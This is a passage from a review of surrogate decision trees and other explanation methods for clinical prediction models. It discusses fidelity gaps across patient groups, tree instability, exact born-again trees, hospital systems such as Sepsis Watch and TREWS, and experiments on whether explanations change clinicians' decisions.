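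Two years later, in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) addressed tasks for which one small tree is a bad fit however the network is trained. They divided patients into groups that doctors already use, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive care, and penalised the network for complexity within each group, so that each group gets its own tree. They also argue that distilling an ordinary network afterwards is a somewhat ill-posed problem, because nothing in its training pushed it towards a form that a simple tree could express. If they are right, a surrogate's low fidelity is often caused by the network, and a better tree-growing program won't fix it.

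### Scores from other medical trees

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* reports R-squared values of 0.54 to 0.67 for its heart-failure trees. It also reports that for 78 to 82 percent of patients, depending on the tree, the tree and its model agreed on whether the predicted benefit from the drug was high or low. These percentages are lower than most in the sepsis and HIV table but easier to interpret. If the models divide patients at the median, as they do elsewhere in the study, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is about 0.55 to 0.65.

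The trees still put about one patient in five in a different benefit group than the model does. For spironolactone, the drug in the largest trial, the model's high-benefit half gained 2.4 points on a quality-of-life scale compared with placebo, and its low-benefit half lost 4.8. A doctor who used the tree to decide who gets the drug would choose differently from the model for roughly 325 of the trial's 1,536 patients. The fidelity figures may also overstate the match, since the researchers describe growing the trees on each trial's patients and don't mention checking them on separate patients.

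The models being copied are weighted sums of patient characteristics, which are much simpler than deep networks. A weighted sum is still hard to copy with a tree three questions deep, because the tree's output can only change in steps. The sildenafil model is itself doubtful, since the difference it found between patients who gained and patients who lost could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The paper also gives two different first questions for that model's tree, one about swelling in the text and one about diabetes in the caption.

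Çoban, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation*, built a surrogate for a model that predicts a complication of kidney stone treatment in children. Doctors can break up the stones with shock waves from outside the body, but the fragments sometimes line up and block the tube to the bladder, a complication called steinstrasse. The researchers trained an ensemble of boosted trees on 685 children at one Turkish hospital and tested it on 122 at another, where it flagged 10 children, 9 of them correctly.

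The surrogate tree uses up to four questions to classify a patient, has 13 end points and agrees with the ensemble 84.4 percent of the time. That figure probably comes from the second hospital's 122 patients, because the study ran its other explanations on them and 103 out of 122 is 84.4 percent. If so, a tree that flagged nobody would have agreed with the ensemble on 112 of the 122 children, or 91.8 percent, because the ensemble flagged only 10. The surrogate disagreed with the ensemble on 19 children, so it must have flagged at least nine whom the ensemble did not.

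The tree's high-risk rule is based on six children, three of whom had the complication. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. The study nevertheless describes the tree's rules as suitable for the bedside. The printed cut-offs are in standardised units (age above −0.52, for example), so a urologist would have to convert them before use. The heart-failure researchers avoided this by building their trees with ordinary clinical units.

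Wongvibulsin and colleagues' sudden-death tree matches its original best among these trees, explaining 88 percent of the variation in the forest's predictions. But most of that comes from its first question, about past hospital stays for heart failure, and the 363 registry patients who had never had one all give the same answer. In the paper's breakdown, the first question explained 1.26 of the total variation of 1.89, and the other six explained 0.41. Those six therefore explained about 65 percent of what the first question left over. This stricter measure is close to the figures for the heart-failure drug trees.

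### Patients for whom the copy is worse

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tree copies the network badly. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients in the invented example are women, and the network flags 50 men and 50 women. The tree reproduces 35 of the men's alarms and 10 of the women's, and adds 10 alarms of its own for men and 5 for women. Agreement differs by only four percentage points, at 95 percent for men and 91 percent for women, but the tree reproduces 70 percent of the network's alarms for men and only 20 percent for women.

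Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. The one medical dataset covered 21,139 intensive-care stays, with death in the unit as the outcome. The researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then fitted several kinds of surrogate to each, including a small decision tree. They compared the surrogates' fidelity for men and women on held-out patients.

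They scored fidelity as plain agreement and as an AUC, which here is the chance that the tree gives a higher score to a patient the original model flagged than to one it didn't. When the tree copied the neural network, the gap between men and women was 2.0 percentage points in agreement and 3.0 in AUC. When it copied the logistic regression, the gaps were 1.2 and 8.1. The logistic regression's own performance differed between men and women by only 3.6 points, so the copy was more uneven than the original.

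The 8.1 figure calls for some caution because, as Balagopalan and colleagues note, this AUC is sensitive to how rarely the model flags anyone. With few flagged patients, a handful of changes in rank can change it substantially. The gaps in plain agreement were small on the medical data, and the large ones came from other fields. When a neural network predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, the tree's agreement with it was 11.5 points below average for the worst-served racial group.

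A gap like this can also mislead anyone who uses the tree to check the network for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between two groups' flag rates under the tree, minus the same difference under the network, equals the difference between the groups in the tree's average error relative to the network. In the invented example, the network flags 10 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The tree flags 9 percent of men and 3 percent of women, so its average errors are −1 and −7 points. An auditor who read only the tree would report a six-point difference between the sexes that the network doesn't have. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a difference that the network does have.

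Attempts to reduce the gaps between the sexes had mixed results. Neither the models nor the surrogates received the patient's sex as an input, but the other variables predicted it well. Growing the tree on equal numbers from each sex looked promising when the tree copied the intensive-care neural network, but substantially increased the gap when it copied the logistic regression. When the researchers trained the neural network to treat the sexes more equally, the tree's AUC gap was 4.1 points, no better than before. Restricting all the models to ten variables that carried little information about sex cut the gaps in agreement to between 0 and 0.6 points, but AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained.

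Later work has extended the idea, mostly to explanations other than trees. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) used Balagopalan and colleagues' two measures of the gap. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of text-reading models on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", and found disparities in their faithfulness. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an earlier health care study in which SHAP and a similar method, LIME, were significantly less faithful and less stable for minority patients.

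It is less certain that such gaps change what doctors do. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that uneven fidelity can lead people to trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and found that larger fidelity gaps produced larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The simulation involved no real decisions and assumed that explanations influence people as they had in experiments on a different task.

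### The same predictions for different reasons

Many hospital measurements rise and fall together, which makes trees unstable. A tree-growing program puts the question that best separates the patients at the top. On the surgical ward, breathing rate and the need for extra oxygen may be almost tied, because patients who need oxygen usually breathe fast. Leaving out a few dozen patients could swap the two and change every question further down. The trees grown with and without those patients might match the network's predictions equally often, but the doctor would see a different first reason in each.

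The direct evidence on whether surrogate trees stay the same across training runs is limited but fairly reassuring. Wu and colleagues retrained their network ten times from random starting points on an artificial task, with a strong penalty for complexity, and seven of the ten trees had the same structure. The sepsis trees were also nearly identical from run to run. But these runs all used the same data, so they don't show what would happen with a different sample of patients, and the networks had been trained so that a small tree could approximate them.

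Feature scores on real hospital data have been less consistent. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared methods for explaining models built with records from Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted an emergency alert on adult wards within eight hours. When these models correctly predicted a patient's deterioration, the explanation methods agreed on the most important factor in 84 percent of cases, on the top two in 20 percent, and on the top three in less than 3 percent. For models that predicted whether children would return to hospital within 30 days, agreement on the top factor was 55 percent.

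Some of this disagreement is harmless. Brankovic and colleagues point out that vital signs depend on one another, so different lists can describe the same clinical pattern. A doctor would probably examine the lungs whether a method listed "low oxygen" or "fast breathing". The disagreement matters more when the listed factors would lead to different actions, or when one of them is an administrative detail such as length of stay.

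The study also shows how hard it is to check explanations against facts. The researchers compared each explanation's top factor with the measurement that later set off the alert. For the boosted trees, the two matched in 48 percent of cases. In nearly 40 percent of cases, though, the top factor was administrative, mainly how long the patient had been in hospital, and such factors can never set off an alert. If the model did rely on length of stay, those explanations were faithful but were counted as failures. When the researchers excluded these cases, the match rose to 75 to 80 percent across the methods.

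A tree can have a high fidelity score without relying on the same features as the network. Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict almost equally well using different features. The same can happen with copies, as when the tree on the surgical ward used vital signs and the network used how often nurses checked on patients. Their risk scores would match only until the ward began checking everyone hourly, which would raise only the network's scores.

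One way to find such a difference in advance is to change a single item in a patient's record and run both models again. If doubling the number of nurse checks moves the network's prediction from 15 percent to 40 percent but leaves the tree's unchanged, the two models are using different information, however closely they agreed on the original records. The altered records have to be believable, and TREPAN's invented patients raise the same difficulty.

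### When the network changes

A fidelity score describes only one version of a network. Hospitals and vendors retrain networks as patients and treatments change, but a tree printed on a card stays the same. Suppose that after an update, the network in the invented example flags 130 patients instead of 100, including 40 of the 60 that the tree flags. Agreement falls only from 93 to 89 percent, but the share of the network's alarms that the tree reproduces falls from 45 to 31 percent.

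Someone therefore has to measure the match again after each update and regrow the tree if necessary. A new tree may use different splits even if the network's predictions have barely changed, so staff who had learned the old tree would have to start again. Local trees avoid part of the problem because the software builds each one by querying the current network. A tree that has replaced the network isn't affected, but it doesn't gain the update's improvements.

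### Copies with no mismatch

Some of these problems disappear if the tree matches the original for every possible patient, which is achievable for some predictors. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, showed how to turn a forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same classification. Such a tree has no fidelity gap between men and women, and any change in a patient's record affects its classification exactly as it affects the forest's.

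The method works because a forest uses a limited number of cut-offs. For example, if its trees test only whether the breathing rate is above 20, 24 or 28 and whether lactate is above 2 or 4, these cut-offs divide all possible patients into 4 × 3 = 12 boxes. Two patients in the same box get the same result on every test in every tree, so the forest makes the same prediction for both. The program searches for the smallest tree that separates the boxes where the forest predicts yes from those where it predicts no. It solves the problem for small blocks of boxes and reuses those solutions for larger ones.

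Ten variables with nine cut-offs each already make ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that checking whether a given tree is exact is just as hard. Their program still found the smallest exact trees for six real datasets, two of them medical, using forests of ten trees with at most eight end points each.

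| Data | End points in the forest | In the exact tree | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| Average of six datasets | 51 | 567 | 33 |

These exact trees are as shallow as possible. When the program minimized the number of end points instead, the breast-cancer tree still had 890, far too many to print on a card. A doctor could not take in the whole tree but could follow one patient's path, because the longest path in the breast-cancer tree averaged about 12 or 13 questions, compared with up to 30 in a forest of ten three-question trees.

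Much of an exact tree's size comes from having to reproduce the forest's vote even on impossible records, such as one that lists a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore also tried pruning every branch that no training patient reached, which left an average of 33 end points. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 percent, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. On the breast-cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.6 percent, so the pruned tree must have classified some new patients differently from the forest.

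Even an exact tree doesn't provide a unique set of reasons. In a worked example in the paper, the tree's first split is not the first split of any tree in the forest, because the program chose it to keep the whole tree small. The exact tree also reproduces only the forest's majority vote, so a patient for whom six of the ten trees voted yes looks the same as one for whom all ten did.

The forests in these tests were small, too. Hospital models often combine hundreds of deeper trees, and the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version keeps the guarantee but produces trees about 20 percent larger. Vidal and colleagues say an exact copy of a neural network is typically not achievable, so a hospital that wanted an exact copy of its predictor would have to choose a small ensemble of trees from the start.

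## Have hospitals used surrogates in the care of patients?

Searches of PubMed for papers since 2024 and of the preprint server arXiv since June 2024 found no surrogate tree in use in patient care, although several of the studies discussed so far describe theirs as ready for the bedside. The searches did not cover news reports or company websites, and a hospital could be using one without having published anything about it. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes decision trees as widely used in clinical practice because they are simple to build and easy to understand, but that description covers decision trees in general, not trees that copy a black box.

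A surrogate can come closer to patients in four stages:

1. Researchers build it from a hospital's past records.
2. They show it to clinicians in a study.
3. The hospital runs it silently on live data, so that it makes predictions for current patients but nobody acts on them.
4. Clinicians use it in care.

Researchers have built many surrogate trees from past records and shown a few to clinicians. None of the systems described below that run on live data is a surrogate tree.

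### A readmission tree built from old records

Most published surrogates, including the Los Angeles intensive-care mimic, have been tested only on past records. In *Interpretable machine learning models for hospital readmission prediction* (2023), Gao, Alam and colleagues built one of the larger examples, a tree that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 or 90 days. They used the records of 58,036 patients at a teaching hospital in Southeast Asia from May 2010 to March 2011. The records were mainly administrative, with items such as length of stay, type of insurance and whether the patient came in through the emergency department.

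The researchers trained a neural network on these records and then generated artificial patients for it to score. TREPAN draws each variable separately, but Gao and colleagues first fitted a set of clusters to the real records and drew each artificial patient from one of them. An artificial patient who is elderly and has several chronic illnesses is therefore more likely to have the long stay typical of such patients. Within a cluster, they still drew the variables independently, so some odd combinations remain.

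They trained one tree on the network's scores for the artificial patients and another on its yes-or-no predictions. These are the results for patients from all specialties in the analysis:

| Model | AUC, 30 days | AUC, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Tree copying the network's scores | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Tree copying its yes-or-no predictions | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 0.660 | 0.664 |
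| Tree trained directly on readmissions | 0.606 | 0.603 |

The tree that copied the scores kept most of the network's AUC and had a higher AUC than logistic regression, which is also readable. The two readable models classified about the same share of patients correctly, with the tree two percentage points ahead at 30 days and nearly two behind at 90 days. As in the Los Angeles study, the result tables compare each model with the outcomes and don't report how often the tree agreed with the network.

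Gao and colleagues do not report any use of the tree in care or any test with clinicians. The records were more than 12 years old when the paper came out. They tested the models on randomly chosen parts of the same data, so the results don't show how well the tree would work for later patients. They checked the tree's reasons against published research on readmission. They suggest that the method could improve trust in such models, but they did not measure trust.

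The tree's inputs also limit how a hospital could use it. One input is length of stay, which staff only know for certain when the patient leaves. The tree would therefore be more useful for planning follow-up than for improving treatment planning during the stay, which is one of the paper's reasons for predicting readmission.

Testing on later patients is a stricter check, though it still uses past records. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) applies this check to models for heart transplantation. A nomogram is a chart on which a clinician scores each variable and reads the risk off the total. In September 2026, the paper described it as still an open question whether a trained black-box model could be turned directly into a nomogram without predicting less well for later patients.

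### What clinicians have seen in studies

Clinicians have seen a few surrogate trees in studies. One sepsis specialist commented on the trees made by Wu and colleagues, and ten clinicians in Pavia assessed local trees for patients with COVID-19. Neither study used the trees in routine care.

Surrogates are also rare in research on cancer scans. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 relied on explanations added after the model was trained. Heat maps and other visual methods made up 163, and feature scores made up 111. Only five used surrogates or similar simplifications, and not all of those were trees. For example, one derived a set of rules to mimic a black box that diagnosed human papillomavirus. The review describes this work as mostly conceptual or at the proof-of-concept stage,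 and it attributes the low uptake to concerns about fidelity and reproducibility.

The count of five depends partly on how the reviewers sorted the methods. They grouped three studies that used local explanations, such as LIME, with the feature scores, although LIME works by fitting a simple model around one patient. Adding those three would make eight out of 305, still less than 3 percent. The review also covered only scans, so its count can't be applied to predictors that use patient records. Trees suit records better because they can split patients by breathing rate or lactate level, while there is no obvious way to split them by individual pixels.

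Of the 371 studies, 45 reported full or partial integration with decision-support software, which presents predictions to clinicians. Partial integration can fall well short of use on patients, so 45 is not a count of models in use, and Fotopoulos and colleagues write that few studies achieved deployment. They don't say whether any of the five surrogate studies was among the 45.

### A silent run in Amsterdam

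In a silent run, a hospital tests a model on live data, which may arrive late or incomplete, before the model can affect treatment. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amsterdam UMC. Each morning, the software estimates the risk that each cardiology outpatient due that day will die or have an unplanned cardiac admission within two years. The eventual aim is to find patients at very low risk who could safely come in less often. The health record shows the estimate with the five inputs that SHAP ranks highest, but only for research.

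The Amsterdam model is an ensemble of boosted trees trained on patients' outcomes, so it isn't a surrogate. Its average AUC of 0.77 comes from past records. The silent run has shown that the software can produce a prediction every day, but the study did not analyse those predictions.

### Sepsis Watch, a network without a surrogate

Duke University Hospital put a deep network into routine care without a surrogate or any other explanation of its scores. The network is part of Sepsis Watch, a system for detecting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Every hour, it estimates whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.

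Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, explain why they did not prioritize explanations when they built their sepsis prediction network. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and US regulations promote the same standard treatment whatever the cause. The team also thought that clinicians could not reliably follow how such a network turns its inputs into a score. They pointed out that doctors already use many laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work.

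Most of the effort went into how staff would use the scores. A nurse from the rapid-response team watches the emergency department's patients on a tablet. If a patient meets the criteria for sepsis or has a score above 60 percent, the nurse phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. Only about 20 percent of the high-risk warnings were correct, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean a 60 percent risk. The phone call was meant to prevent alarm fatigue, in which staff ignore warnings because there are so many. An earlier system at the hospital had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 percent of its notifications.

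The team also worked to build relationships with the staff. Clinicians helped choose the inputs and the warning threshold, and four of those who had helped with the design tried the system during a three-month silent run. At staff meetings, the team presented local cases that the network had detected and others that it had missed. They also told users in a one-page fact sheet that the model's output did not include reasons for a high score. The nurses added their own step of reading the patient's chart before phoning, so that they could answer the doctor's questions.

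The people who built Sepsis Watch wrote this account while the trial of its effects was still under way. It's good evidence that a hospital can bring a neural network into care without explaining its predictions, though doing so takes a good deal of staff time. It can't show whether patients benefited or whether explanations would have helped.

In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight nurses at Duke, four of whom had helped develop the system. The doctors trusted the system less than the nurses did. They sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, but the nurses had no way to find out.

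One doctor suspected that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, because a call from Sepsis Watch always seemed to come an hour after the doctor ordered one. If so, the network's predictions were partly based on the doctor's own suspicion of infection. A faithful surrogate could have helped to check this, but a tree that used only vital signs and blood results would have hidden the effect of ordering a culture, just as the tree on the surgical ward hid the nurses' checks.

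### Reasons that users had little time for

Another sepsis system, TREWS, did show reasons for its alerts. Its alert page listed the patient's measurements and starred those that most influenced the prediction. The software chose them by replacing each value with the average for all patients and measuring how much the predicted risk changed. The stars are therefore a simple kind of feature attribution, not a surrogate.

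For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital in the United States. None of them fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. They did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decision, and they had little time to look at features such as the stars.

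Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mostly from seeing how it behaved with different patients, and from colleagues' recommendations and studies of its performance. The timing of the alerts probably helped too. At clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which gave the doctor something to check at the bedside.

These findings come from one hospital where staff had taken to the system, and Henry and colleagues caution that other hospitals may be less receptive. The interviews also record what clinicians believed about their own decisions, so a clinician who said the stars made no difference may still have been influenced by them.

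### A dashboard with a distilled model inside

*Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard at Hartford HealthCare, a US hospital group. At 8 each morning, the dashboard sorts about 1,500 patients into three groups by their risk of dying, needing intensive care or needing an emergency team within 24 hours. A patient is in the highest group if the risk is above 12 percent or has risen by 6 percentage points since the previous day. The predictions come from boosted trees trained on outcomes, with an AUC of about 0.80.

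SHAP scores helped the developers find problems in the model. For example, it repeatedly gave high-risk alerts for patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, who might not want aggressive treatment. It's less clear whether doctors see SHAP explanations on the dashboard. The paper's abstract presents them as part of the system, but its description of the screen mentions only each patient's location, current service, risk and recent changes in risk. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the system is in use, describing it as a current triage tool in the abstract but as under testing in a later section.

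The software that these hospitals run on patients' data does contain a distilled model, but a doctor could not read it, and it does not explain a patient's risk. It is a small language model, trained to mimic the larger ClinicalBERT, that turns each patient's lists of drugs and diagnoses into numbers. Bertsimas and colleagues chose it because it is faster than the larger model.

### Override logs without fidelity scores

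Clinicians respond to a TREWS alert by confirming that the patient has sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it until they know more. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered a response to 89 percent of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.

Henry and colleagues don't report how faithfully the stars reflected the model's reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when its stars were misleading. The papers on Sepsis Watch and the Hartford dashboard don't compare overrides with fidelity either. The searches were for surrogate trees, not for hospitals that record both overrides and fidelity, so such a hospital may exist. On the surgical ward, a record of both would have to include the network's 40 percent, the tree's 25 percent and the doctor's decision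 to call the intensive-care team or treat the pain.

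## Does showing an explanation change what clinicians do?

Hospital logs record how clinicians responded to a warning that came with an explanation, but not how they would have responded without one. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians advice with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. In some experiments, clinicians shifted their decisions further towards the advice when it was explained. In others, the explanation made no measurable difference to decisions, even among clinicians who said it made them trust the system more.

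Most of these explanations were feature scores, highlighted records or written text. The exception is the Pavia study, in which Bergomi and colleagues showed ten clinicians local trees alongside SHAP scores and a Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another. They designed the study to collect clinicians' perceptions and preferences, and only two of the ten took part in the think-aloud sessions.

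Moving closer to advice helps only if the advice is right. On the surgical ward, the doctor gave the network's 40 percent a weight of 0.4. If a tree shown beside the prediction had moved her estimate to 31 percent instead of 22, the weight would have been 0.7. The larger shift would help the man if he was deteriorating, but waste the intensive-care team's time if he was only in pain. Several of the experiments used only correct advice or had no agreed right answer, so they measure how persuasive an explanation is, not whether it improved anyone's judgement.

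### Experiments in which explained advice weighed more

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, analysed the answers of 28 healthcare workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw a recurrent neural network's prediction and estimated again. Everyone did this for two patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well.

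The screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot. The explanation turned the dots blue for diagnoses that had mattered to the prediction, and added yellow dots for conditions the patient did not have but that would have changed it. A short written summary appeared underneath. According to the paper, the method is removal-based, meaning that it measures an item's influence by how the prediction changes when the item is removed, and it also uses medical knowledge to choose what to highlight. The paper doesn't specify whether a surrogate tree produced the highlights, and the participants did not see one.

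The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002). A median of 0 means that more than half of the participants did not change their estimate after seeing the prediction alone. The network's advice always counted as 100 percent, so with a weight of 0.31, a nurse who started at 40 percent would end at about 59 percent.

Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the network was right, so any move towards its advice was a move towards the right answer. Their formula ignores whether an estimate moved towards the advice or away from it. A nurse who dropped from 60 to 40 percent after the network predicted a heart attack would score 0.5, the same as one who rose from 60 to 80. With 28 people and one patient for each version, a few such answers could affect the result.

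*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) was a larger experiment that tested two levels of explanation instead of one. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice included only the system's result, the result with SHAP scores, or the result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The table gives the average weight of advice by seniority and by department. The last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the format had no effect.

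| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |

The weight rose at each step in all six groups, although the differences for fellows and for surgical departments could be due to chance. Faculty, the most senior of the three levels, started with the lowest weight, and theirs rose most. The third format added the interpretation to everything in the second, so the study can't show whether the interpretation would have worked as well without the SHAP scores. The study's main outcome was acceptance, which goes up whether an explanation has helped a clinician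 or misled one.

### Experiments in which explanations added little

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors on a decision they make at work. Each doctor reviewed 16 sepsis cases, four of them for practice, and chose the next hour's dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw the doses given to similar patients, the dose suggested by a system called AI Clinician, or that dose with an explanation.

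The researchers compared the doses different doctors chose for the same patient. Compared with no suggestion, an AI suggestion without an explanation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and a suggestion with one shifted it by 85. For the blood-pressure drug, both shifts were 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

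AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation on the screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This explains why the system put the patient in the group, but not why patients in the group should get more fluid. Some of the doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons. Specialists do not agree on a correct dose for such patients, so nobody could score the shifts as better or worse care.

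*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in Vienna in which 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care doctors rated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts. The doctors had four hours in total and took about three minutes per patient. They believed two independent AI systems were advising them, one with explanations and one without. In fact, both systems gave the same number for a given patient, based on an existing risk score. The explanation was a graphic of influential factors with randomly generated values.

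The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). The median obscures the fact that doctors did not change their estimates at all in 30 percent of cases and typically moved halfway toward the advice in the rest. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a much smaller effect, but the small difference they found was toward giving the advice less weight when the graphic was shown.

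Family doctors seem to have reacted similarly to explanations of cancer risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier British experiments with QCancer, a regression formula that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors. Its estimates changed doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26 percent of the time and reversed the decision 3 percent of the time. A follow-up added a chart of how much each factor counted, but the chart did not increase trust in the formula or use of its advice.

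More explanation may even have done harm in a breast-cancer experiment. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They did ten images alone and then ten at each of four levels of support:

1. The network's diagnosis.
2. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes.
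3. The same, with the estimated position of the tumour.
4. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked.

Trust stayed at about 3 on a five-point scale throughout. Accuracy was about 74 percent at the first two levels and roughly seven percentage points lower at the last two. Compared with the first level, clinicians at the fourth agreed slightly less with the network and took about 55 percent longer to decide.

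Everyone went through the levels in this order, though, so by the fourth they had already read 40 images. Tiredness or harder images in the later sets could explain the slower and less accurate answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the extra detail did not raise trust than that it caused mistakes. The extra detail also showed only where the network detected a tumour and with what confidence, not what made the tumour look malignant.

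### What clinicians say and what they do

Panigutti and colleagues found that the explanation changed participants' estimates but not their stated trust, which was almost the same with and without it (p = 0.881). The participants' comments help explain why. More than half asked for an explanation when they saw only the prediction, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor said it crowded the screen and slowed the decision.

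In the Vienna experiment, by contrast, the graphic did not make doctors follow the advice more, but those who remembered both systems months later gave the one with the graphic a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4. A developer who collected only trust ratings would have concluded that the explanation worked in Vienna and failed in the heart-attack study.

Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors how useful the explanations had been, and the average rating was about 2 out of 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the doses that came with an explanation any more closely. The researchers concluded that such ratings are a doubtful way to judge explanations.

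Self-reports still have some value. Laxar and colleagues also asked the doctors how much the software had influenced them overall, and their answers correlated closely with their actual weight of advice (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In the blood-product study, clinicians' trust, satisfaction and usability scores all correlated with acceptance. Doctors may be fairly good at judging how much a system influences them but much worse at judging what its explanation contributed, since that requires guessing what they would have decided if they had seen only the number.

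This matters for reading Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, whose task is very close to the one on the surgical ward. Their neural network estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented high-risk patients, based on real records, with three kinds of explanation for each:

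- **Attribution** gave each measurement a score for its effect on the risk.
- **A counterfactual** showed which measurements would have to be different, and by how much, for the patient to drop out of the highest-risk 5 percent.
- **A rule** gave conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group. In one example these were lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any extra oxygen.

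Of the three, the rule is most like a path through a surrogate tree. After each explanation, participants rated whether it had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages were 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, all between neutral and "agree somewhat". Every participant saw explanations for every patient, so the study has no comparison group without them and shows only that clinicians tended to agree that the explanations had raised their trust.

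One of its measures came closer to behaviour. Participants ranked the five measurements they thought most important for the patient, and could change the ranking after each explanation. They changed the rank of 0.81 measurements on average after attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Attribution had an advantage because the researchers made it include every measurement that appeared in the other two explanations. It showed 5.6 measurements on average, while the others showed 3.8. The participants never had to accept or override a prediction, so a change in the ranking might not mean they would have treated the patient differently.

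Even a record of which advice clinicians accepted or overrode can miss much of what they did with it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. The doctor on the ward might do the same by treating the man's pain and repeating his lactate test in an hour. A hospital log would probably record that as an override, even though the warning had changed his care.

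### Charts, text and examples

Rago and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its format. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students QCancer predictions with explanations from either SHAP or Occlusion-1, a simpler method that sets one input to a healthy value and measures how far the predicted risk falls. SHAP explanations were shown only as charts, while Occlusion-1 explanations were shown as charts or text. Participants rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10 but made no decisions about patients.

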